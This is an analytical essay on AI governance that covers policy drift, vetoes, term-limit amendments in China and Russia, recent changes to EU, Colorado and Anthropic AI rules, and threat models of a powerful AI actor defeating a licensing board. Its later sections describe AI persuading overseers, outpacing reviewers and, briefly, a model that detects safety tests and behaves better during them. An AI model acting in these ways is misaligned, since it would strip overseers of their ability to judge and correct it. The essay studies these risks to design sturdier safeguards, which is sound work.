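The political scientist Jacob Hacker showed that things can change even when a veto successfully blocks changes to the rules. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) examines why Americans had less protection against illness and loss of income, although most public social programmes had survived attempts to cut them. Part of his explanation was *drift*, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because the world changes.

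His clearest example is a 1974 law on employee benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid for care directly. Until then, insurers ran most plans and spread the cost of illness across many firms. Companies rushed to set up exempt plans, which let them avoid state rules and share less of that cost with other firms. To keep the exemption, employers then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength and the many obstacles to passing a law.

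An AI company could do something similar. Suppose a law requires safety tests before a company releases a model to the public, but exempts models that the company uses only internally. The company could keep its most powerful models in-house, where they might do more to concentrate power than a public chatbot would. It could then lobby against any change to the exemption while publicly supporting the law.

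A compute limit can weaken even without an exemption, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same computing power, as Scher and colleagues note. If these improvements cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that initially needs ten times the legal limit will need only 1.1 times the limit after two years. About a month later, a company could train it legally. If lowering the limit takes four votes out of five, a requirement meant to protect the limit, the company needs only two friendly board members to block the change.

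Aarne and Petrie identify the same problem in their plan for chips. If every state must approve a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks decides how much risk everyone runs. Adding states makes it more likely that one will be very tolerant of risk.

*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) reports that drift is most likely when veto points are numerous and binding, political parties are polarised and rules don't update automatically. For example, if prices rise by 3% a year and legislators don't raise the minimum wage, it loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Tying the wage to inflation prevents this, because opponents would then have to win a vote to let it fall behind.

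Drift isn't always deliberate. Legislators may have other priorities, and Hacker warns against assuming that every gap between a programme and people's needs is intentional. Galvin and Hacker studied four areas of American policy where drift had occurred and found that it led the people it harmed to organise and demand new rules. Congress eventually passed major reforms in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance.

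Even the successful reactions are only mildly encouraging for AI. Congress passed its major health reform in 2010, 36 years after the law on employee benefits. People harmed by drift in an AI law might have far less time to organise, and the company that gained from the drift might grow stronger in the meantime.

### Vetoes that weaken with time

One way to limit a veto is to let it delay a decision but not block it for good. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent. Another way is to let other people override the veto. The US Congress can overrule a president's veto by a two-thirds vote in both houses, although it rarely does. An override helps only if enough people outside the veto holder's control will vote for it. A president whose party held more than a third of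 the seats in either house could usually block a stricter AI law.

A third possibility is to require a smaller majority after a delay. In the satellite organisation Intelsat, according to Forethought's report, the United States needed an extra 12.5% of the votes for some decisions, and this fell to 8.5% after 60 days.

If MacAskill's AGI project copied these numbers and counted only the founders' votes, the United States would first need 12.5 of its allies' 15 percentage points (83%), and after 60 days only 8.5 (57%). That might be acceptable for budgets, but it would be reckless for deploying a powerful model or unlocking its weights, because the United States could wait two months and then act with much less support. Intelsat's weaker requirement applied to contracts and satellite launches, which are uses of power. In an AGI project, it would be safer to weaken vetoes over corrections to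 the rules and keep vetoes over the most dangerous actions at full strength.

The licensing board could use this approach for its compute limit. A proposal to tighten the limit would need four votes at first, but three would be enough after 60 days. Two opponents would have 60 days to show that the proposal was a mistake, and a reason to offer a compromise before they lost their veto. If waiting that long would be dangerous, three members could impose the tighter limit provisionally in the meantime. A proposal to loosen the limit would always need four votes.

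Drafters can also change what happens when nobody agrees. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with expired rules could fall back on a stricter basic set, which would allow small computing jobs and perhaps most ordinary uses of AI. A company that wanted to train larger models would then need an agreement, and could no longer get its way by blocking one. But a state that was behind in AI could refuse every update and hold its rivals to the basic rules. Aarne and Petrie think that major states would reject an indefinite halt to their most advanced research, and that the first versions of the technology probably could not support such a fallback.

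A faster route for stricter rules also gives people a reason to disguise looser rules as stricter ones. Suppose tightening a limit takes three board members' votes and loosening it takes four. Three members could then vote to halve the compute limit for every company and, in the same proposal, exempt data centres that work for the military. The limit would be lower, but a president who wanted to misuse military AI would be freer than before. Drafters could require a separate vote on each exemption and treat it as a loosening, so that it needed four votes.

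## Telling error correction from erosion

A separate vote on each exemption would expose any loosening hidden in an otherwise stricter rule. It helps less when the change is visible but people disagree about whether it is good. If the licensing board votes four to one to raise its compute limit and publishes supporting tests, the record would look the same whether the decision corrects an error or removes a protection.

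Premise 5 of the argument for locking in procedures holds that revisions will correct errors more often than they remove protections. Drafters can't guarantee this, because a procedure that lets people remove mistaken rules also lets them remove sound ones, and people rarely agree at the time about which rules are mistaken. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on who uses the procedure and whether anyone else can recognise erosion early enough to stop it.

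### Lawful changes that weaken democracy

Constitutional lawyers have studied the same problem in national politics. In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, David Landau (2013) described how would-be autocrats amend or replace constitutions to make themselves hard to remove from office and to disable or pack the courts. Military coups have fallen out of favour, so these leaders use lawful constitutional change instead. Their countries still hold elections but become much less democratic. Landau thought the usual legal defences, such as letting courts strike down amendments, were hard to use against this or easy to avoid.

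Not every amendment that helps a leader is abusive, so the term needs a test. Landau and Dixon (2020), in *Abusive Judicial Review*, call a constitutional change abusive if it makes the constitutional order meaningfully less democratic. They measure this against the "democratic minimum core" that they would also place in a constitution's upper tier. They chose a narrow standard so that the label wouldn't depend on contested ideas about what else democracy requires.

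Even with a narrow standard, they don't think anyone can write a list of abusive changes. Relaxing a presidential term limit may do little harm in a country with strong opposition parties and independent institutions, but great harm where the president is also taking over the courts and the electoral commission. Sometimes observers can judge the effect only in hindsight, which may be too late if the change concerns a very powerful AI system.

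Motives are hard to read too. When judges approve an antidemocratic change, Landau and Dixon call the ruling abusive only if the judges meant to attack the minimum core. The judges might instead have misjudged the consequences, or given way to avoid a fight that would destroy the court. Landau and Dixon would respond more gently to honest mistakes than to deliberate attacks. That distinction makes sense when deciding whether to punish a judge, but it matters less to people living under an AI rule. A board member who honestly misreads a safety test can free a dangerous company from the rule just as a corrupt member can.

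Dixon and Landau (2022) add in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that people repair damaged democracies through the same mechanisms used to damage them, including amendments, statutes and changes in executive behavior. In Hungary, two-thirds votes served both to damage democracy and to repair it.

### Term limits in China and Russia

In 1982 China limited its president to two consecutive five-year terms, to prevent another reign as long as Mao Zedong's, according to UPI (2018). The limit would have ended Xi Jinping's presidency in 2023. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress removed it, with 2,958 votes in favour, two against and three abstentions, as NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) records. The deputies followed the amendment rule, which requires a two-thirds majority of all deputies. They voted by secret ballot, according to *China's Political Season* from CGTN, the state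 broadcaster.

The 2018 amendment that scrapped China's presidential term limits would have passed even if the constitution had required approval from 99% of the Congress's 2,980 deputies. But the Communist Party controls who becomes a deputy, and censors tried to suppress online criticism of the plan, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China officially scraps presidential term limits* (2018). Meeting a high threshold is evidence of broad agreement only if the voters were free to refuse.

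Officials said the change would bring the presidency into line with Xi's posts as head of the Party and of the military, which have no term limits. NPC Observer points out that the presidency is largely ceremonial and the Party post is more powerful. So the old limit had restrained Xi less than it seemed to. However, the same amendment set up a supervision commission and limited its national head to two consecutive terms, so the drafters apparently still saw a use for term limits for other offices.

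Russia's constitution barred presidents from serving more than two consecutive terms, so Vladimir Putin was due to leave office in 2024. The 2020 amendments tightened the limit to two terms in total, but they didn't count terms that current and former presidents had already served. This exception covered only Putin and Dmitry Medvedev, and it allowed Putin to run again in 2024 and 2030 (*The Content of the 2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*, IACL-AIDC Blog, 2021). As in the licensing board example, the change tightened a rule while exempting the person it was most needed to restrain.

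The change went through quickly, according to *Examining the legitimacy and legality of the ad hominem term-limit waiver* (2023), a memorandum by the Dutch politician Pieter Omtzigt for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. Putin proposed constitutional reforms on 15 January 2020. A member of parliament added the waiver on 10 March, and both houses approved the whole package the next day. This table compares the steps in the two countries.

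| Possible safeguard | China, 2018 | Russia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Large majority in the national legislature | Over 99% of deputies in favour | Both houses approved |
| Time for debate | About two weeks after the plan became public | One day between the waiver and parliament's final vote |
| Consent of regional legislatures | None needed | All approved within two days |
| Review by a court | None | The Constitutional Court approved within two days |
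| Popular vote | None | Voters approved, over three months after Putin signed the law |

On paper, Russia used more safeguards than China. Omtzigt summarises why they failed, drawing on the *Interim opinion on constitutional amendments and the procedure for their adoption* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts. The commission concluded that changes this important called for a constitutional assembly, which nobody convened. Russian law also required separate bills for unrelated subjects, but voters got a single yes-or-no question on a package that covered social rights, same-sex marriage and the waiver. The vote was held under special rules that, unlike those for an ordinary referendum, did not give opponents airtime or oblige state bodies to stay neutral.

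The Russian government skipped procedures that might have constrained it and added a court review and a popular vote, which looked like constraints but could not have stopped the amendments. Under the constitution, the amendments had to take effect once parliament and the regions had approved them. Critics objected that the constitution mentions neither added step, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*.

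The Russian authorities replied that parliament, the regions and the people had all agreed to the amendments, and that voters could still reject Putin at an election. They also argued that the amendments moved power from the president to parliament, and that this justified restarting the count of presidential terms. Omtzigt answers that the government had imprisoned its real opponents or driven them into exile, and that parliament had completely failed to hold the president to account. If he is right, neither voters nor legislators could check the president in the way the authorities claimed.

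Under the Venice Commission's test for such cases, an amendment that strengthens or prolongs the power of a high office should apply only to future holders of that office. We can use this test without knowing the ideal number of presidential terms, and Putin's waiver plainly fails it.

### Three changes to AI rules

Recent changes to AI rules are harder to judge. The EU's Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and set August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed the regulation in November 2025 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives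 final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council followed on 29 June.

Supporters had a practical reason for it, since companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines that would tell them how to comply (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*). Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, also stressed competitiveness and legal certainty (Politis, *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*). Civil society groups saw it as a retreat under pressure from large technology companies and American deregulation. The lawyers Loring and Ramsden find some truth in both accounts (*The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, 2026).

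The critics can point out that the AI Omnibus was one of ten packages that simplified EU rules in areas from agriculture to chemicals (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Politicians evidently wanted lighter regulation for reasons that had little to do with AI. But the missing standards were a real problem, and a delay was a sensible response.

The details fit that reason less well. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other compliance tools were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around more easily. However, the duties will now not start until December 2027, even if good standards are ready in January. The delay also has a lasting effect. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly,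 so a later start exempts more systems.

Colorado went further and replaced its law. In May 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. The law would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with public reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They failed to agree on amendments in 2025, but in a special session they delayed the start date from February to June 2026.

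The law then met opposition from outside the state. A December 2025 executive order from President Trump criticised it by name. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

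The 2024 law therefore never took effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Its replacement starts on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

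Supporters of the change worried about costs for small businesses and school districts, and about companies leaving the state. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) stresses that legislators repealed significant parts of the original law. But the bill was more than a concession to industry. It followed several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*) and had broad support from both parties (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). Loring and Ramsden add that the March draft behind it covered more kinds of software than the 2024 law did.

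In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3, in February 2026, without needing a legislature's approval. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised regular risk reports and public safety roadmaps.

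Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's 2024 policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3 of the policy made competition a much more general reason not to pause. Under the 2024 policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company published them. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree, although people outside it would bear most of the risk.

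### Five questions about a change

The definitions of error correction and erosion suggest asking whether a change serves the rule's purpose, whether new evidence prompted it, and who gains from it. The answers are often disputed, so it also helps to ask whether the people exposed to the risk could object and whether anyone can undo the change later. This table applies these questions to the cases.

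| Question | Term limits in China and Russia | EU delay | Colorado's new law | Anthropic's pause pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change serve the rule's purpose? | No | Partly, if standards make the duties workable | Partly, since people learn about automated decisions but lose some protection | Disputed |
| Who gains? | The sitting president | Many companies | Many companies | Anthropic |
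| Did new evidence prompt it? | No | Yes, alongside political pressure | Mostly cost forecasts, a lawsuit and federal pressure | Mostly competition |
| Could those at risk object? | Not freely | Yes | Yes, though the final bill took only two weeks | In public, but without a vote |
| Can people reverse it? | Only with great difficulty | Mostly, since the duties start automatically | Yes, with a new statute | The policy yes, but perhaps not the results of training |

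The questions pick out the term limits easily, but those were easy cases. They also give some wrong or ambiguous answers.

Whether a change serves a rule's purpose depends on how broadly someone states that purpose. If the pause pledge was meant to stop Anthropic from training models it couldn't make safe, dropping it defeats the purpose. If it was meant to reduce the danger from AI overall, dropping it might serve the purpose, provided that rivals would have gone ahead anyway. With a broad enough purpose, almost any change looks like a correction. Drafters can limit this by writing a narrow purpose into the rule and making that purpose harder to amend than the details.

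Asking how many people gain from a change, and whether they made it themselves, is more informative than asking who gains. Asking who gains can mislead whether the change loosens a rule or tightens it. Correcting a compute limit that is too strict always helps the companies it restrains. Chemical companies gained from stricter limits on CFCs because they could sell substitutes, but the limits were still right. Russia's waiver helped two people, one of whom signed it, whereas the EU's delay helps thousands of companies, most of which had no vote on it.

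It is hard to demand evidence about a law that has never taken effect. Colorado could not have learned from experience what its 2024 law would cost, and it would be silly to make a state enforce a bad law just to collect proof. But legislators can still separate reasons that concern a particular law from reasons that would apply to any law. Loring and Ramsden describe a series of retreats, in which Canada's AI bill died and the EU withdrew a proposal on liability for harm from AI. They trace the pattern partly to laws that were written before the standards needed to apply them, and partly to fear of losing business to less regulated countries. Missing standards are evidence of a flaw in a law, whereas fear of competition would push governments to loosen even sound laws.

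The chance to object is of little use if objecting is dangerous. The near-unanimous vote in China should itself have worried observers, because nearly 3,000 people rarely agree on anything important. Objections also need to reach someone with some power to act on them. Anyone could criticise Anthropic's new policy, but critics had to hope that the company would listen.

Reversibility is the most useful of the five because people can often judge it without agreeing about motives. If the EU's delay was a mistake, the duties still begin in December 2027 unless legislators vote again. If the licensing board wrongly raises its compute limit, it can lower it the next day, but it can't undo the training of a model that someone has already copied. Reviewers therefore need to look at what people could do while the looser rule is in force.

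Writing the questions down also carries a risk. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models governments that use AI in administration and check its decisions against stable criteria. The checks make blatant abuse easier to detect, but a later leader with bad intentions can study which actions get flagged and find harmful ones that pass. In Peterson's model, once the checks already deter open violations, making them more auditable and more uniform can increase the danger. A president who knew the five questions could commission a friendly study, hold a short consultation and give a few other people the same exemption in order to pass them. Peterson wants governments to keep standard procedures but make the checks harder for insiders to learn. An AI board could, for instance, rotate its reviewers and let them ask unannounced questions.

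### What imperfect questions are good for

Suppose that of 100 proposals to loosen AI rules, 80 are corrections and 20 are erosions. Reviewers who use the five questions flag 16 of the 20 erosions and wrongly flag 20 of the 80 corrections. Only 16 of the 36 flagged proposals (44%) are erosions, so banning flagged proposals would block more corrections than erosions. But of the 64 unflagged proposals, only 4 (6%) are erosions. The questions are therefore accurate enough for choosing which proposals need more time or more votes, but not which ones to forbid.

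The result depends on who makes the proposals. If 80 of the 100 are erosion and the reviewers are just as accurate, 16 of the 31 unflagged proposals (52%) are erosion, so the reviewers' approval gives little assurance that a proposal is a correction. Premise 5 is a claim about this mix of proposals, which could shift toward erosion as people who want to escape the rules gain influence over who may propose and approve changes. The AI cases don't show what the mix is today. The EU and Colorado changes combine corrections with lost protection, and neither involves someone trying to seize power.

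### Making rules harder to loosen than to tighten

A mistake in one direction can be harder to undo than a mistake in the other. If the licensing board sets its limit too low, companies lose time and money, but the board can raise it later. If the board sets the limit too high, a company might train a model that helps it block any future reduction. This is the case for treating raising the limit differently from lowering it.

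Scholars of constitutional change have considered supermajorities and timing rules as defences against would-be autocrats, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. Requiring more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten it, as the licensing board does with four and three, protects against a narrow majority but not against a leader who controls nearly all the voters, as in China. Requiring consent from a body that the leader doesn't appoint would often give more protection.

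A waiting period gives opponents time to find hidden exemptions and organise. Russia's waiver went from proposal to court approval in six days, which left almost no time for either. A six-month wait would have helped, but only if the government had let opponents campaign. Waiting also has drawbacks. If legislators had needed to wait six months after adopting the EU's Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have begun in August 2026 without the standards and stopped again early the next year. Companies would have spent money preparing for a few months of confused enforcement. A waiting rule works better if officials must check well before a deadline whether it still makes sense.

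A *second vote after an election* lets the public replace legislators before a change becomes final. Sweden normally requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Finland has a similar rule, but parliament can pass an amendment at once by a two-thirds majority if five-sixths of those voting declare it urgent.

This protection depends on a fair election. Hungary's government won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, and Putin's party did so in 2021, after the authorities had jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The wait could also last four years, which is far too long for changing a compute limit. A wait that long would suit rules that should seldom change, such as those that protect reviewers from dismissal. Finland's exception would still allow an urgent fix to those rules if nearly everyone agreed.

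*Published reasons* take little effort and let outsiders ask the five questions. But the EU and Anthropic both explained their changes, and the explanations didn't settle whether the changes were justified. Reasons would be more useful if they included a prediction that could fail. For example, if the board raised its limit on the grounds that models just above the old one are harmless, it would also have to state what would prove it wrong, such as an independent test in which one of these models helps to design a weapon. If that happened, the old limit would return automatically until the board voted again. This wouldn't undo any training done in the meantime, but it would prevent others from training models above the old limit.

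Drafters can also delay a change so that whoever proposes it doesn't benefit right away. This extends the Venice Commission's test to AI. Suppose a president asks Congress to let one person command more military AI systems. Congress could agree but have the change start with the next presidential term. A president who thinks the old limit weakens the armed forces would still have a reason to support the change, while one who wants the extra systems for himself would have much less. The delay does nothing if he expects to stay in office, and it could be dangerous in a war. But it screens out some bad proposals without requiring anyone to prove what the president intends.

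### Whether a bias toward tightening freezes errors

I-CONnect's *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* accepts Landau's diagnosis of abusive change but calls his proposed safeguards unviable and "needlessly conservative", because they would also block just changes. It describes the cure as almost as problematic as the disease. The same objection applies to AI governance rules that are hard to loosen. Like frozen rules, they would lock in errors, but only those that make the rules too strict.

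The errors can also add up. Suppose that over 20 reviews, the evidence supports cutting the compute limit by a fifth in ten and raising it by a quarter in the other ten. These changes cancel out, so the limit should end where it began. But tightening is easier, so the board makes nine of the ten cuts and only five of the ten increases. The four extra cuts leave the limit at 0.8⁴, or 41%, of where it should be. Even though no single decision was unreasonable, the board might block years of useful medical research.

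Very strict rules can also make people abandon the whole system. Colorado's legislators repeatedly failed to agree on amendments to the 2024 law, then repealed and replaced it. The repeal may be unconnected to those failures, since the lawsuit and the federal government also pushed legislators to act. But companies that can't get an outdated limit raised will have more reason to lobby against the board itself.

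A stricter rule can also be a form of erosion. A government might set safety requirements that only a friendly company can meet, which would remove the rivals that kept the government from depending on that company. Landau and Dixon similarly warn that when courts ban a political party to protect democracy, even judges who act in good faith may overestimate the threat from that party and help another movement monopolise power. The higher threshold should therefore apply to any change that frees a powerful actor from a check, even if the change is a stricter rule for someone else.

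Supporters of unequal thresholds can answer much of the objection by making quick restrictions temporary. Three board members could still tighten the limit at once, but the change would lapse after a year unless four members confirmed it. Lasting changes in either direction would then need four votes. If the board confirmed only five of its nine cuts, the five increases would cancel them out.

However, two friendly members could end a restriction that everyone needs by refusing to confirm it. Whether that is worse than keeping a limit that is too strict depends on how likely the original rule is to be wrong. Temporary tightening suits the compute limit, which may soon be out of date. The reviewers' right of access to evidence is much less likely to be a mistake, so drafters could make it permanently harder to weaken than to strengthen.

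## Whether the procedures hold against an actor with far stronger AI

A right to see evidence is of little use to reviewers who can't understand it or whose objections are ignored. Both problems become more likely once one actor has far stronger AI than others. Premise 4 is that lawmakers can keep procedures fixed while using them to change the substance of the rules. The evidence for it so far comes from governments and companies that needed other people's cooperation, which such an actor might not need.

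An AI company with that advantage could defeat the five-member licensing board in four ways. It could openly defy the board by training a huge model without a licence. It could win over board members with arguments, money or threats. It could act or find loopholes faster than the board responds. Or it could wait for better algorithms to make the compute limit meaningless, which is called drift. This table compares a limit the board can revise with one that lawmakers have fixed in a constitution.

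| How control fails | The revisable limit, compared with a fixed one | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the rule | About equally vulnerable | History, plus conjecture about AI |
| Someone wins over the decision-makers | More vulnerable, because they can lawfully change the limit | Experiments on members of the public |
| Someone outpaces the reviewers | Mixed, because it is easier to update but invites repeated requests | A mathematical model and records of late reviews |
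| The rule drifts | Less vulnerable, if nobody blocks updates | Case studies of American social policy |

### Ignoring the procedure

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give a dictator almost unlimited authority for up to six months. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, gives the example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator wasn't vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused.

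In 82 BC Sulla captured Rome with soldiers loyal to him and became dictator with no time limit. A permanent six-month limit would have restrained him no better than one the Senate could revise, because his army controlled the city. A fixed limit does have the small advantage that everyone can tell when a dictator has stayed for a seventh month, so his opponents know when to act. If the limit changes often, he can claim to be following the latest version.

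Nobody has yet seen a leader defy the law by relying on AI instead of soldiers, so the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe are conjecture. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) likewise treats the collapse of democratic institutions after human-level AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Such work can explain how a collapse might happen, but it can't establish how likely one is.

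### Winning over the people who decide

A fixed compute limit stays in the constitution even if every board member turns against it, although they might stop enforcing it. If the board can revise the limit, the company can get rid of it lawfully by convincing only four members.

The best evidence on whether AI could do the convincing comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, using methods registered in advance. The researchers analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated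 it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved participants, compared with the control group.

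| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

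AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

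These results suggest some simple safeguards for the licensing board. It could limit the length of submissions, ban private conversations with the company's AI, and have independent staff check every factual claim. A waiting period should also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, in a follow-up they had not preregistered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, the company could keep talking to board members during the waiting period, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

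The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, whereas officials have expert staff and hear from rival lobbyists. Knowledge of the issue protected participants only modestly, as AI's lead was 5.4 points among those who knew a lot and 7.0 among those who knew little. The experiments also measured shifts on an agreement scale rather than votes. But if AI raised each member's chance of backing a bad change by 13 percentage points, the nine-member council with a six-vote threshold would pass it 14% of the time instead of 2.5%. A company with far stronger AI than its overseers might persuade better than the models in these experiments, and it could also use bribes and threats, which the researchers didn't study.

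### Outpacing the reviewers

The new leader in Peterson's model, who learns what passes the government's compliance checks, could also outpace reviewers by having staff draft an order, test it, revise it and try again many times. If each draft has a chance *p* of passing, weakening a constraint on the leader and staying in force long enough to matter, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

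Suppose *p*, the chance that any one draft works, is 1%. If ten agencies try two drafts each, the chance that at least one works is 18%. If AI lets each agency try 20 drafts, that chance rises to 87%. If the courts also reversed abuses quickly enough to cut *p* to 0.2%, the chance with 20 drafts each would fall to 33%. These numbers are illustrative, and Peterson's argument is mathematical rather than based on measurements of real governments.

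Human officials make it harder to search for wording that will pass review. They can refuse, leak a draft to the press or disagree about what the rules mean. Automated checks are more consistent, so wording that passes at one agency will probably pass at others.

Peterson's argument is compatible with keeping records. He separates auditability, which lets outsiders see and challenge decisions, from uniform criteria, which let insiders reuse a successful trick. In his model, auditability always reduces the danger and uniformity increases it. He would limit how many drafts officials can test, separate those who test an order from those who carry it out, and let courts reverse abuses quickly.

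Peterson expects governments to adopt AI faster than they build these protections, because the savings come quickly, while the protections need new laws and independent staff. Later governments might fix only part of the problem, since their agencies would already depend on the system. He concedes that clearer criteria could also leave fewer grey areas to exploit, and that the danger would shrink or disappear if this effect were strong enough.

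Each request to raise the limit or grant an exemption gives a company another chance to get past the licensing board. A fixed limit gives it fewer chances, though its lawyers can still test what counts as a single training run, and the limit can't adapt to a new training method. A lot also depends on whether the company may train while the board is deciding. If it may train until the board objects, it might finish before the board does, whereas even a slow board can hold it back if it needs approval to start.

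### Drift and checks that weaken together

Revisable rules hold up better than fixed ones as AI changes, because the board can lower an outdated compute limit if nobody blocks the vote. But procedural guarantees can also weaken as AI changes. For example, the reviewers' right to see safety tests is less useful if a model detects the tests and behaves better during them.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that forcing companies to disclose information works for simpler software but not for the newest AI models. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, was hard to check because its maker kept the method secret, but a competent statistician could have checked it if a court had ordered disclosure. Reviewers could have every file for one of the newest models and still not know how it will behave outside the tests.

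Rost rated six arrangements for overseeing AI, from court rules on COMPAS to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies. People's ability to understand and contest decisions was under strain more consistently than the authorities' ability to correct a system or cope with failures. But he gave all the ratings himself. The arrangements for the most capable AI also tended to be the weakest by design, so his sample can't show whether the AI's capability or the weak design caused the strain. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

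He argues more broadly that checks can lose their independence. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. Each check can work when another fails. But they all depend on the overseers being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. Without that ability, the overseers couldn't follow its explanations, tell whether its answers were true, or know when to replace anyone.

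Three independent checks that each miss an abuse one time in ten will all miss it only one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same judgement, and that judgement is wrong one time in ten, they will all miss it one time in ten, and adding a fourth check that relies on the same judgement would not help.

Rost tests his argument on an imaginary AI that is far more capable than any human institution and holds a limited legal mandate. People can override it and must periodically reauthorise it, so the arrangement already includes a veto and a sunset clause. He concludes that it would still fail four of his six standards for legitimate authority. One objection is that he assumes this result, because democratic standards require people to understand how they are governed, and he defines the AI as beyond their understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on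 the same standards, which shows that the standards aren't impossible to meet. But if overseers can't judge an AI's performance, any check that depends on their judgement fails almost by definition. The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish that AI will become so much more capable than human institutions.

It also concerns an AI that holds authority itself, whereas premise 1 is about people who command obedient AI. Voters can understand a president's ambitions even if they can't follow the plans his AI draws up, and police can arrest him if they are willing.

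Even so, Rost's argument helps sort checks by how much judgement they need. Anyone can see that a six-month term has ended, and an inspector can confirm that a data centre has no power. Deciding whether safety tests justify a higher compute limit is much harder. Under a capability gap, the simple checks should hold up better, and many of them are fixed substantive rules. This is a serious problem for premise 4 because the procedures that are best at correcting errors also tend to rely most on judgement.

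### Negotiating before or after the gap opens

If people can't yet write good rules for advanced AI, they could promise to negotiate new ones later, when they know more. But by then one party may be so far ahead in AI that it can dictate the terms. They could bargain on more equal terms by negotiating before that gap opens, though they would know less.

Suppose one country leads in AI and reaches an agreement with the other countries. Each side gets what it would have had without the agreement, plus half of the extra value the agreement creates. The mathematician John Nash proposed this kind of solution to bargaining problems in 1950. The numbers in the table are invented.

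| | Total value of an agreement | Leader without one | Others without one | Leader's share | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gap | 100 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| After the gap | 120 | 90 | 2 | 104 | 16 |

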